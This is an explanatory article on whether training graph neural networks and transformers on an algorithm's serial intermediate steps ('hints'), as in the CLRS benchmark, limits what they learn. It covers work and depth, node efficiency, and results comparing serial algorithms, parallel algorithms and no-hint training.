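# Serial and parallel computation in neural networks: does training on step-by-step procedures limit what they learn?

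## What does it mean to train a network on the steps of an algorithm?

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the weights in that arithmetic until the outputs are right. All the units in a layer compute at the same time, whereas most textbook algorithms were designed for a machine with one processor and so run one step at a time. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have trained networks to imitate such algorithms, for instance to sort a list or find the shortest path between two points on a map. They often train the network on the algorithm's *trajectory* as well as the right answer. The trajectory is the sequence of intermediate states leading to the answer, and training penalises the network wherever its predicted states differ from these.

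Researchers disagree about whether training a network on the steps of an algorithm is a good idea. A network that learns the steps might keep working on inputs far larger than any in its training. But it might also end up doing operations one at a time when it could do thousands at once. To make the disagreement precise, we need a measure of how serial a computation is and some detail about how the training works.

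### Work and depth

A single processor can add eight numbers by adding the first two, then adding each remaining number to the running total. This takes seven additions, and each must wait for the previous one to finish. In *Thinking in Parallel*, a set of class notes on parallel algorithms, Vishkin (2010) instead adds them in rounds, with all the additions in a round done at the same time. The first round adds neighbours in four pairs, the second adds the four results in two pairs, and the third adds the last two. This also takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 additions, but only three rounds.

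The *work* of a computation is the total number of operations, here seven either way. The *depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations that must wait for one another, and it drops from seven to three. Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun (2023), in *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms*, describe depth (they also call it span) as the running time with an infinite number of processors. With $P$ processors, work $W$ and depth $D$, the running time $T$ satisfies

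$$\max(W/P,\ D) \le T \le O(W/P + D).$$

Adding processors reduces the $W/P$ term but not the depth $D$. When summing $n$ numbers, the work $W$ grows in proportion to $n$, but the depth grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so with enough processors a million numbers can be summed in about twenty rounds.

No scheme can add eight numbers in two rounds if each operation combines only two values. Utrecht University's *15 Work Span* shows by induction that after $i$ rounds a value can depend on at most $2^i$ inputs, so two rounds reach only four of the eight. But a single unit in a neural network can sum thousands of inputs in one step, so depth depends on what counts as one operation.

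Complexity theorists use depth to classify whole problems. *NC* contains the problems that a parallel machine can solve in polylogarithmic depth (some fixed power of $\log n$) with a polynomial number of processors. Theorists treat these as the efficiently parallelisable problems. *TC0*, a class inside NC, contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. The gates in these circuits may take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1. Constant depth means that a long input gets no more serial steps than a short one. Sorting is in TC0, which matters for the discussion of insertion sort below. An *inherently serial problem* is one that a single processor can solve in polynomial time but for which theorists believe no efficient parallel algorithm exists. This belief rests on the conjecture that some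 polynomial-time problems are outside NC.

### Neural algorithmic reasoning and the CLRS benchmark

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021), Veličković and Blundell describe their subject as building networks that can execute algorithmic computation. They point out that a correct sorting routine sorts every list of every length, while a network trained to sort is not guaranteed to do so even for lists of one fixed length. But algorithms need clean input in a prescribed form. A route-finding algorithm, for example, needs one number per road, and live traffic data do not come in that form. Veličković and Blundell therefore propose training a network to imitate the algorithm on clean synthetic data, freezing its central part, and then attaching new input and output layers that learn to handle the raw data.

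The benefit of training a network on an algorithm's steps, if there is one, is in handling inputs that the algorithm cannot take directly. Sorting short lists is a test bed for that, although one could just run the algorithm on the lists themselves. In *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay in The Gradient, Veličković quotes a reviewer who was "not sure that this research should even exist" and concedes that no network will execute an algorithm better than the algorithm itself.

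*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard test bed, CLRS, named after Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Veličković and colleagues began with 94 algorithms and data structures from the book and kept 30. They excluded NP-hard problems because nobody can reliably generate correct answers for large instances. They also excluded tasks with numerical outputs and algorithms that allocate new memory as they run, such as merge sort. The remaining 30 include four sorting algorithms and twelve graph algorithms, and the rest cover searching, scheduling, dynamic programming, string matching and geometry. Researchers still use CLRS; *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026), for example, relies on it as a widely adopted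 benchmark.

For each run of an algorithm, the benchmark stores the input, the output and a time series of intermediate states, called *hints*. Every input is represented as a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between pairs of them. The input to a shortest-path problem is already a graph. For sorting, each list element becomes a node that carries its value and position, and by default edges connect every pair of nodes.

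The network that runs on this graph has an encoder, a processor and decoders. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, spell out what happens at each step:

1. The encoder, a set of linear layers, maps the inputs and the current hints to vectors of 128 numbers, one vector per node, one per edge and one for the graph as a whole.
2. The processor, a graph neural network, carries out one round of *message passing*. For every pair of nodes it computes a message from the two nodes' vectors and the edge between them. Each node keeps the largest value in each coordinate over all its incoming messages, and combines the result with its own vector to get a new one.
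3. The hint decoders turn the new vectors into a prediction of the algorithm's next state, which goes back into the encoder for the next step. After the last step, the output decoder produces the answer.

In symbols, with $\mathbf{z}_i$ for node $i$'s current vector, $\mathbf{e}_{ij}$ for the edge and $\mathbf{g}$ for the whole graph, step 2 is

$$\mathbf{m}_i = \max_{j} f_m(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}_j, \mathbf{e}_{ij}, \mathbf{g}), \qquad \mathbf{h}_i = f_r(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{m}_i),$$

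where $f_m$ and $f_r$ are small networks whose weights training sets. All nodes update together. On a graph of 64 nodes that makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 messages per step, and yet the step adds only a small fixed amount of depth.

The processor applies the same weights at every step, so it can run for longer on larger inputs. An ordinary network with a fixed stack of different layers can do only a fixed amount of computation, and Veličković points out in The Gradient that a much larger input should need more steps. In the original benchmark, the number of recorded hints sets the number of processor steps even at test time, so the network never has to determine when to stop. The baselines for SALSA-CLRS, a later benchmark with sparser graphs, also run for the true length of the trajectory, according to *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026).

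Training minimises a loss with two parts, which Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \sum_t \mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{\text{hint}}.$$

The first term measures the error in the final answer. The second adds up the error in the predicted intermediate states over all steps $t$. Ibarz and colleagues average the hint losses instead of summing them, which changes the balance between the two terms. *No-hint training* drops the second term, so the network is not trained to match particular intermediate states.

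When a network's predictions are fed back in as input, an error at step 2 corrupts the input to step 3, and errors accumulate over a long trajectory. The usual remedy is *teacher forcing*, which gives the network the correct previous state during training instead of its own prediction. Veličković and colleagues did this at random, with probability 0.5 at each step. Without it, the losses tended to grow uncontrollably along the trajectory when the hints included unbounded numerical values. But the correct states are not available at test time, and a network trained on them can come to depend on them. Ibarz and colleagues stabilised training by other means and removed teacher forcing altogether. It had badly hurt performance on the sorting algorithms, though it helped on one string-matching task.

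What researchers mostly want to know is whether the network stays correct on inputs much larger than those in training, or *size generalisation*. The original benchmark trains on 1,000 trajectories per algorithm, with 16 nodes each, and tests on 64 nodes. Ibarz and colleagues kept the test size and trained on a mixture of sizes up to 16. The usual score is *micro-F1*, which pools all the individual predictions and computes

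$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts correct positive predictions, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses. In sorting, each node must point to exactly one predecessor, so a wrong pointer is one false alarm and one miss, and the score reduces to the share of pointers that are right. This is more lenient than it sounds. At 98% on lists of 64, the average list still has about one wrong pointer and is therefore not sorted.

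In the first results, the plain message-passing network scored above 90% on nearly all tasks at 16 nodes. At 64 nodes it averaged only 45% over the eight families of algorithms, and the best baseline averaged 51%. Accuracy on bubble sort fell from 94.5% to 5.3%, while accuracy on breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node one layer at a time, stayed close to 100%. Ibarz and colleagues later raised the best average to 74% with several changes, including dropping teacher forcing.

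### Insertion sort, step by step

Insertion sort keeps the front part of a list sorted and extends it by one element at a time. Veličković and colleagues use the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 as their example. Each node holds a pointer to its *predecessor*, the element just before it in the current order, and the first element points to itself. The network changes these pointers instead of moving the values, because moving values would require it to output numbers. Two further hints each mark a single node. $j$ marks the element at the position the scan has reached, and $i$ marks the element the algorithm has just inserted.

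| Step | Current order | Mark $i$ | Mark $j$ | Predecessor pointers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5→5, 2→5, 4→2, 3→4, 1→3 |
| 1 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2 | 5 | 2→2, 5→2, 4→5, 3→4, 1→3 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 4 | 5 | 2→2, 4→2, 5→4, 3→5, 1→3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 3 | 5 | 2→2, 3→2, 4→3, 5→4, 1→5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 5 | 1→1, 2→1, 3→2, 4→3, 5→4 |

Step 3 inserts the 3 after the 2 in the sorted part 2, 4, 5. The 3 now points to the 2, the 4 points to the 3 instead of the 2, and the 1 points to the 5 instead of the 3. Everything else stays the same. The mark $j$ stays on the 5 throughout this example because the largest value so far always ends up at the end of the sorted part. During training, each row of the table is the target for the network's prediction from the row above. The last row's pointers are also the final output.

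The textbook procedure has more steps than this. To insert the 3, it compares 3 with 5 and shifts the 5 along, compares 3 with 4 and shifts the 4 along, then compares 3 with 2 and stops. It makes eight such shifts to sort the whole list. Veličković and colleagues left this inner loop out of the hints on purpose, because a graph network can compare the new element with all the others in a single round of message passing. They describe a general effort to "compress" the hints for parallel hardware, which usually means leaving out any loop that only scans the data for the best item.

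So the reference trajectory is already partly parallel, but it is still much longer than the shortest one possible. It keeps the outer loop, with one step per inserted element, which makes 15 steps for the training lists and 63 for the test lists. Each step changes at most three pointers. On a test list, a network that follows the hints has to leave the other pointers, about sixty of them, unchanged while it exchanges 4,096 messages.

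### Why supervise the steps, and why not

The main argument for hints is that answers alone give too little information about the procedure that produced them. Many functions sort a thousand lists of 16 numbers correctly, including some that rely on the lists having 16 elements. Veličković and colleagues note that a small set of inputs and outputs may not be enough to identify the underlying algorithm statistically. Hints rule out many of these functions, and a network that has learned the rule leading from each row of the table to the next can apply it 63 times, not only 15. Evidence for this predates CLRS. In the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths, $k$ iterations are enough to find every shortest path of at most $k$ edges, which gives a natural training target for each step. Veličković recounts in The Gradient that networks trained on such targets, which used a shared processor and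 took the maximum over messages, generalised to graphs five times larger than those in training.

One could go further and train a separate module for each small subtask, then assemble the modules by hand. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that this can generalise perfectly, but they worry about new tasks that nobody knows how to break into subtasks. A network trained with hints can still be trained as a whole, and its weights can be reused for a task that has no hints.

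Hints also give researchers a limited way to check whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Insertion sort, heapsort and quicksort return identical outputs for identical inputs, so only the intermediate states can show which of them, if any, a network is running. However, Veličković and colleagues remarked that networks trained on hints usually deviate from the target algorithm in subtle ways, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos warn that training on hints does not guarantee that a network's internal computations follow the algorithm.

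Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, argued that hints may force a network to learn sequential steps where parallel processing would be preferable. They allowed that following a set trajectory might help with interpretability and generalisation. But someone has to design the trajectory separately for each algorithm, and one that suits a processor with one round of message passing per step may not suit a different architecture. They also suspected that a network can learn to predict the hinted states as a side task, without using them to reach the answer. Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023), in *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, put the point about parallelism more bluntly, saying that teaching sequential algorithms to these networks contradicts their parallel nature. Veličković had led the work on CLRS,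 so his co-authorship suggests that the dispute is more about which steps to use as intermediate targets than about whether to use such targets.

Compressing the CLRS hints only partly answers the objection. Sorting is in TC0, so a constant-depth circuit can do it in principle, but the compressed trajectory for insertion sort still grows with the list. For other algorithms, the recorded steps may be close to the best available, in which case a network loses little by copying them. The value of hints should therefore vary by task, as it did in *FloydNet* (2026), a recent architecture tested on CLRS. Hints improved performance on six tasks, including depth-first search, but not on most of the others. However, the networks with hints had far fewer layers because of memory limits.

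### The same question for transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, process all the words of their input together through a fixed stack of layers. Those layers are the only serial steps in one pass, and their number stays the same however hard the problem is. Theorists have used this to place a single pass of a standard transformer within TC0. A language model gets more serial steps by writing a *chain of thought*, intermediate text that comes before the answer, because each word it writes becomes input to the next pass.

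Training a model on written solutions is much like training a graph network on hints. It also uses teacher forcing, since the model normally sees the correct preceding text while it learns to predict the next word. Veličković remarked in The Gradient that step-wise supervision seemed to be gaining ground in language models, and researchers have since written out the CLRS trajectories as text and fine-tuned language models on them. However, the written steps set targets only for the text, not for what the layers compute between one word and the next.

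## Why might copying a serial algorithm waste a parallel network?

When a graph network follows the hints for insertion sort, at most three pointers change at each step, but every node computes. Engelmayer and colleagues devised a way to measure this mismatch. They argued that the network does far more computation than the algorithm needs, and that training has to find a more complicated function than it would for a parallel algorithm. The wasted computation can mostly be shown by counting operations, but the experimental evidence that the mismatch makes learning harder is more mixed.

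### Nodes as processors

In parallel computing, efficiency is the number of operations a task needs divided by the number the hardware could have done in the time taken. If one processor needs $C$ operations, and $p$ processors finish the task in time $t$, their efficiency is $C/(pt)$. Sixty-four processors that finish 64 times as fast as one have an efficiency of 1, and efficiency drops when some of them are idle.

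Engelmayer and colleagues apply this to graph networks by treating each node as a processor (in the hardware sense, not the network component that CLRS calls a processor). Edges are the channels between processors, and each layer, or each step of a CLRS network, is one tick of a common clock. The analogy comes from Loukas's *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (2019), which proves that message-passing networks can compute whatever a set of machines exchanging messages in synchronised rounds can compute, as long as the layers are powerful enough and the nodes can tell one another apart. Loukas defined a network's *capacity* as its depth times its width, where width is the length of the vector at each node. Engelmayer and colleagues use the number of nodes as the width instead, so their capacity counts every node update in a run of the network.

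They then define *node efficiency* as

$$\eta = \frac{C(n)}{c(n)},$$

where $C(n)$ is the number of operations the algorithm takes when run serially on an input of size $n$, and $c(n)$ is the capacity of the network that executes it. The definition assumes that each node does one constant-time operation per layer. If so, $\eta$ is the share of node updates that do useful work.

A serial algorithm does its $C$ operations one after another, so the network needs $C$ layers. One node would be enough to do the operations, but the network needs $n$ nodes to hold the input. Its capacity is therefore at least $nC$, and its node efficiency is at most

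$$\frac{C}{nC} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

A parallel algorithm that spreads the same $C$ operations evenly over $n$ nodes needs only $C/n$ layers, which brings the capacity down to $C$ and the node efficiency up to about 1.

Messages cost computation too. An edge is *active* at a step if the receiving node's operation uses information stored at the sending node. With $a(t)$ active edges at step $t$, out of $m$ edges in total, the *edge efficiency* over $T$ steps is

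$$\epsilon = \min_{x_n} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{a(t)}{m},$$

where the minimum runs over all inputs $x_n$ of size $n$. A single processor can read only a few values at a time, so a serial algorithm uses a constant number of edges per step and $\epsilon$ is of order $1/m$. An efficient parallel algorithm can reach order $n/m$. On a complete graph, where $m$ is about $n^2$, that is still only $1/n$.

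Both measures are relative to the algorithm, not the task, so a network can have high node efficiency while executing an algorithm that solves the problem wastefully.

### Sorting 64 numbers

Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, comparing neighbours and swapping them if they are out of order. Each pass puts one more element in its final place. For 64 elements, the passes take 63 + 62 + … + 1 = 2,016 comparisons, done one at a time.

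*Odd-even transposition sort*, which Habermann proposed in 1972, compares many neighbours at once. In odd rounds it compares positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. In even rounds it compares positions 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. A list of $n$ elements needs at most $n$ rounds. On the five-element list from the insertion-sort example, it runs as follows:

| Round | Positions compared | Order afterwards |
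|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4 | 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 |
| 2 | 2–3, 4–5 | 2, 3, 5, 1, 4 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3–4 | 2, 3, 1, 5, 4 |
| 4 | 2–3, 4–5 | 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 1–2, 3–4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

With 64 elements, each odd round makes 32 comparisons and each even round makes 31. Over 64 rounds that comes to 32 × 32 + 32 × 31 = 2,016, exactly as many as bubble sort makes. The work is the same and only the depth differs:

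| | Bubble sort | Odd-even transposition sort |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2,016 | 2,016 |
| Layers | 2,016 | 64 |
| Capacity (layers × 64 nodes) | 129,024 | 4,096 |
| Node efficiency | 1.6% | 49% |
| Messages on a complete graph | 8,257,536 | 262,144 |

The 49% figure understates how many nodes are in use, because each comparison occupies two nodes but counts as one operation. In an odd round, all 64 nodes are in use. Neither algorithm is a good way to sort, though, since the best comparison sorts need on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons, or about 400 for 64 elements.

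Odd-even sort could also, in principle, let a network do without most of its edges. *Positional Attention* (2024) points out that which machines communicate in such an algorithm depends only on their positions, not on the values they hold. Engelmayer and colleagues could not use this advantage because their network changes predecessor pointers, as in the other CLRS sorting tasks. An element's neighbour in the current order can therefore be any node, so the network needs the complete graph.

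### Idle nodes have to learn to do nothing

At every step, even an idle node in a graph network receives messages from all its neighbours and passes them through the same learned functions as the busy nodes. To keep the node's information until the algorithm needs it, those functions have to return its old state unchanged and map the irrelevant messages to a constant. Engelmayer and colleagues expect this to be hard in practice, and expect relevant information to fade over many layers.

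In the bubble-sort example, each comparison uses two nodes, so each of the 64 nodes takes part in 63 comparisons on average and is idle for the other 1,953 steps. If a node's state had a 99.9% chance of staying intact at each idle step, and nothing corrected the errors, it would still be intact after all 1,953 steps only about 14% of the time. In odd-even sort, only the elements at the two ends of the list are ever idle, and only in every second round.

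Dudzik, von Glehn and colleagues (2023) made much the same argument in *Asynchronous Algorithmic Alignment with Cocycles*, which shares an author, Veličković, with the previous paper. They describe learning to leave a state unchanged as a non-trivial problem, and note that nearly all messages are redundant in a purely sequential algorithm, where only one node at a time has something to send. However, they changed the network and kept the algorithms. If a node updates by taking the maximum of its old state and the incoming messages, then receiving the same message twice has no effect, because $\max(x, x) = x$. They extended this so that repeated calls to the message function would do no harm either. On several sequential tasks in CLRS, including depth-first search and topological sorting, the extended network gave less variable results or generalised better than one with the maximum rule alone.

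Other designs make it easier to leave idle nodes unchanged. Ibarz and colleagues had already added a learned gate that lets a node keep its old vector. Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling GNARLy Problems*, go further and have the network choose only which node to act on, while ordinary code carries out the update. Unchosen nodes keep their recorded state automatically, so the network does not have to learn to preserve it, but the trajectory is still long because the network picks one node at a time. The difficulty of learning therefore depends on the architecture as well as the algorithm, whereas any faithful copy of the serial steps requires the extra depth.

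### Three pairs of algorithms

Engelmayer and colleagues tested their argument by training networks on a serial and a parallel algorithm for each of three tasks.

For sorting, the serial algorithm was bubble sort and the parallel one was odd-even transposition sort. For searching a sorted list, the serial algorithm was binary search, which halves the range of possible positions at each step. In the parallel version, all nodes compare their own elements with the target at the same time, and a graph-level output gives the position. On 64 elements, this takes 64 comparisons, while binary search needs about six. But the network needs 64 nodes with either algorithm, and the parallel version reduces the capacity from order $n \log n$ to order $n$.

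The third task was to find the *strongly connected components* of a directed graph, which are the largest groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. CLRS uses Kosaraju's algorithm, built on depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up. The parallel alternative picks a node and has the network run two breadth-first searches at once, one for everything reachable from that node and one for everything that can reach it. The nodes found by both searches form one component, and the algorithm repeats the process on the remaining nodes. It could also search separate parts of the graph simultaneously, but Engelmayer and colleagues left this out because each extra search would have needed its own set of features.

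They trained four kinds of processor for 2,000 iterations each, with 128 numbers per node and three random seeds. DeepSets is an architecture for unordered sets, GAT weights incoming messages by learned attention, MPNN is the plain message-passing network, and PGN is a variant developed for pointer-based data structures. Training inputs had between 4 and 16 nodes, and test inputs had 64. The table shows micro-F1 scores as percentages, with standard deviations across the seeds.

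| Algorithm | DeepSets | GAT | MPNN | PGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 67.2 ± 10.2 | 3.4 ± 1.2 | 79.8 ± 5.8 | 77.2 ± 9.2 |
| Parallel search | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 0 |
| Bubble sort | 57.5 ± 4.5 | 28.6 ± 13.6 | 34.5 ± 9.3 | 50.9 ± 17.8 |
| Odd-even sort | 77.8 ± 5.3 | 34.3 ± 20.0 | 52.4 ± 23.4 | 62.0 ± 25.9 |
| Components, serial | 26.2 ± 8.7 | 28.9 ± 2.5 | 34.0 ± 1.1 | 35.1 ± 3.1 |
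| Components, parallel | 41.1 ± 14.4 | 76.6 ± 4.9 | 75.0 ± 6.2 | 82.3 ± 2.2 |

The parallel version had the higher average in all twelve comparisons and was also faster to train. On inputs of 16 nodes, odd-even sort took less than a quarter as long to train as bubble sort, and the other two parallel algorithms took less than half as long as their serial counterparts. This is roughly what we would expect from the trajectory lengths, since bubble sort needs 120 steps at that size and odd-even sort needs 16.

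The sorting scores are very noisy. For three of the four processors, the gap between the two algorithms is smaller than the standard deviation of the parallel version. Engelmayer and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 32 and with 8 numbers per node. The parallel version scored higher in 23 of those 24 comparisons. The exception was the MPNN with 8 numbers per node, which scored 40.8% on bubble sort and 30.6% on odd-even sort. Scores also varied erratically with size. GAT scored 64.6% on odd-even sort with 32 numbers per node but only 34.3% with 128. With three seeds, it is plausible that the parallel version is better at sorting, but the size of its advantage is unknown. The search and components results are much more reliable.

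### Does efficiency explain the scores?

The largest gains did not come where efficiency improved most, which counts against wasted computation as the reason serial algorithms are hard to learn. The MPNN and PGN gained 41 and 47 points on the components task, about twice as much as on search and well over twice as much as on sorting. Yet Engelmayer and colleagues list the same worst-case efficiencies for both components algorithms, $1/n$ for nodes and $1/m$ for edges. The parallel algorithm's worst-case capacity, of order $n^3$, is no better than the serial algorithm's $n(n+m)$. Engelmayer and colleagues reply that the worst cases are rare and that typical runs are much shorter, which fits the shorter training time.

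A more likely reason for the accuracy gain is that the parallel algorithm replaces depth-first search with breadth-first search. In breadth-first search, nodes can repeat their computation without changing anything, both before the search reaches them and afterwards. All nodes can therefore follow the same rule at every step. Some still do no useful work, so efficiency is low, but none has to learn when to stay idle. Depth-first search has no such rule, because each node has to wait for the search to come back from its siblings. Engelmayer and colleagues themselves treat breadth-first search as a special case, and conclude that efficiency correlates only loosely with accuracy. Low efficiency can harm learning, they find, but high efficiency does not guarantee success.

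As Engelmayer and colleagues acknowledge, the assumption of one operation per node per layer is also shaky. Approximating a single machine instruction may take a whole subnetwork. Conversely, a node can take the maximum over 64 messages in one layer, while a serial machine would need 63 comparisons. The compressed hints for insertion sort rely on this. Their 63 steps on 64 nodes give a capacity of 4,032, slightly less than that of odd-even sort. Had Engelmayer and colleagues compared odd-even sort with insertion sort instead of bubble sort, they would have found no saving in depth. The penalty applies to trajectories that proceed one operation at a time, and several CLRS trajectories do not.

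### Different hints and different data

The paired tasks differ in more than parallelism. Binary search runs on a complete graph, while parallel search runs on a graph with no edges. Parallel search also has an extra node to hold the target and a hint marking which elements are no larger than the target. The hints for odd-even sort include a marker for which nodes are about to swap and another for whether the round is odd or even, which acts as a simple clock. Any of these differences could make a task easier regardless of how many steps it takes.

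Georgiev, Buffelli and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning* when their network did badly on binary search. (Georgiev also co-wrote the parallel-algorithms paper.) In the CLRS version of the task, targets of 0.25 and 0.35 have the same correct answer in the list 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, even though 0.35 belongs after the last element. The researchers removed such cases, adopted an output format like parallel search's, and trained the network to also predict which elements are smaller than the target.

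Their network looks for a state that further updates would leave unchanged, rather than stepping through an algorithm. It receives no hints and no information about the number of steps. It scored 59.0% on the original task and 85.7% on the revised one. A shorter reference trajectory cannot explain this gain, because the network did not follow a trajectory on either task. At least for this network, the cleaner data, output format and extra training target account for the whole improvement.

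Ordinary step-by-step networks, also trained without hints, did almost equally well on binary search and parallel search. The PGN scored 94.7% on binary search and 95.7% on parallel search, and a stronger network that passes messages among triples of nodes scored 93.3% on both. In the earlier experiment, the PGN had scored 23 points higher on parallel search. Georgiev and colleagues trained for about 300,000 updates, compared with 2,000 in that experiment, so it is unclear whether the longer training or the lack of hints closed the gap. Either way, a graph network can evidently learn binary search well even though the algorithm is serial.

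The same experiments support the argument about wasted computation more strongly. Georgiev and colleagues used the time per test example as a rough measure of how parallel the learned procedure was. Their network took 0.026 seconds on insertion sort, compared with 0.568 for a network that ran for the algorithm's full number of steps. On strongly connected components, it took 0.025 seconds compared with 0.402. It was slower on breadth-first search and on the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm, whose CLRS versions are already highly parallel. Accuracy rose from 27% to 87% on sorting, but only from 41% to 44% on strongly connected components, even though the network was sixteen times faster there.

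### Stronger networks on the serial tasks

No later work seems to have rerun the three pairs on stronger architectures. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) cited the result as a reason to include distributed algorithms in its benchmark, but did not compare them with serial versions. Results on the two distributed algorithms it added show that a parallel algorithm can still be hard to learn. A PGN trained without hints on graphs of up to 16 nodes scored 97% at 1,600 nodes on finding a maximal independent set (a set of nodes with no edges between them, to which no further node can be added). On computing the largest distance from a given node, it was right on every random graph of 800 nodes but on none of the planar graphs of that size. Minder and colleagues suggest that part of the difficulty may be having to output larger numbers on larger graphs.

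Researchers have meanwhile made much progress on the serial versions. *Recurrent Aggregators in Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Xu and Veličković, 2024) makes each step of the network more serial instead of changing the algorithm. It uses a recurrent network to read each node's incoming messages one at a time, in list order. This network scored 95.8% on bubble sort, well above any of the odd-even sort results. The best scores in the paper's comparison for binary search (86.0%) and components (53.5%) both came from an earlier architecture, so the parallel components algorithm still had a clear lead in 2024, at 82.3%.

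That lead has since disappeared. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports that its model averages 100% on bubble sort, 98.9% on binary search and 90.6% on components, and that *FloydNet* reaches 100%, 94.5% and 90.1% without hints. Both networks use a lot of computation. *FloydNet* stores a vector for every pair of nodes and updates each pair using every possible third node, which makes 64³ = 262,144 combinations per layer on a 64-node input. A network can evidently do a lot of redundant computation and still be highly accurate.

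However, a network can score perfectly on the bubble-sort task without running bubble sort. Nobody appears to have trained these newer networks on the parallel trajectories, so it is unknown whether those trajectories would still help on components. Accuracy on sorting cannot improve further, but a network that copied bubble sort faithfully would still need 2,016 steps for a list that odd-even sort finishes in 64.

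## Do networks learn better when the steps are not imposed?

Engelmayer and colleagues trained networks to copy parallel steps instead of serial ones. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks on inputs and answers alone, without these steps, which are called hints. Their networks did better on most tasks than networks trained on ordinary hints, and by November 2026 a network trained without hints had the best average score on the CLRS benchmark. But training with hints can still work better if the training loss uses them differently. The advantage of training without hints also seems to come more from an easier loss and a better architecture than from parallel computation.

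### Insertion sort with and without hints

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova dropped hints partly because hints are laborious to design and risk imposing a serial order. Another reason was that a network free to choose its own procedure may find a new one, and researchers who work out what it does could learn something about designing algorithms.

Two networks were trained on insertion sort, one with hints and one without, and compared on test lists of 64 numbers. After each processor step, the predecessor pointers were read out and those that matched the network's own final answer were counted. In the network trained without hints, almost all the pointers matched after the first few steps. The network trained with hints updated its pointers more gradually and partly in sequence.

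For comparison, insertion sort has sorted the first 32 elements when it is halfway through such a list. An element's pointer is then final only if the element and its eventual predecessor are both among those 32, which happens about a quarter of the time. A network that copied the algorithm's steps would therefore still have about three quarters of its pointers to finalize at that point.

The no-hint network can finish early because finding predecessors on a complete graph takes very little depth. A node's predecessor is the node with the largest value smaller than its own. In principle, a node could receive the values of all smaller nodes in a single round of message passing and keep the maximum, so the task does not require 63 rounds.

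Agreement with the final answer shows when a network's predictions stop changing, not whether they are correct. Gradual settling also doesn't prove that the hint-trained network sorts step by step, since Mylonas and Spyropoulos found that many intermediate states of such a network already contain the sorted list before insertion sort would have finished. However, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that the hint-trained network struggled to learn how its intermediate pointers relate to its final ones, which fits their suspicion that a network can treat the hints as a separate task.

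### Repairing the no-hint network

In the standard CLRS set-up, dropping the hints changes the loss and also removes the loop that feeds each predicted state back into the encoder. This loop amounts to an extra round of message passing. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova put the loop back without any targets, so that the network could use it for whatever information helped. They also gave the loop the same format on every task, a soft mark on each edge, because the original hint formats might steer a network towards the textbook algorithm even without supervision.

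They also removed the position of each element from the input wherever the answer does not depend on it, leaving positions only for depth-first search, topological sorting and strongly connected components. They based the number of processor steps on the size of the input rather than on a particular algorithm.

With these changes, the four CLRS sorting tasks become one task, since only the hints and the step counts had distinguished them.

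The repaired network scored 90.7% on sorting when it ran for as many steps as insertion sort. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova then tried the step counts of the other three algorithms. The network scored 91.1% with quicksort's count and 89.7% with heapsort's, both of which grow roughly as $n \log n$, and 91.0% with bubble sort's, which grows as $n^2$. The standard error was about eight points each time, so the experiment could not have detected a small effect. But if the network needed a short run to sort well, it would probably not have scored about the same with 2,000 steps as with 63.

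### Lists with the same order

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also looked for a way to guide the intermediate states without prescribing them. The lists 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 and 90, 20, 70, 40, 10 contain different numbers in the same relative order, so any algorithm that sorts by comparing elements makes the same moves on both. For each training list, they drew a second list with the same relative order and penalised the network if it represented the two differently.

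Let $f_t(X, i)$ be the vector for node $i$ of list $X$ after step $t$, let $X'$ be the matching list, and let $\phi$ be a learned measure of similarity. The added loss at step $t$ is

$$L_t = -\sum_{X}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp \phi\big(f_t(X,i),\, f_t(X',i)\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp \phi\big(f_t(X,i),\, f_t(X',j)\big)}.$$

This *contrastive* loss is small when node $i$ in one list is more similar to node $i$ in the other list than to any other node there. The same condition applies at every step, so the loss does not favour one order of operations over another.

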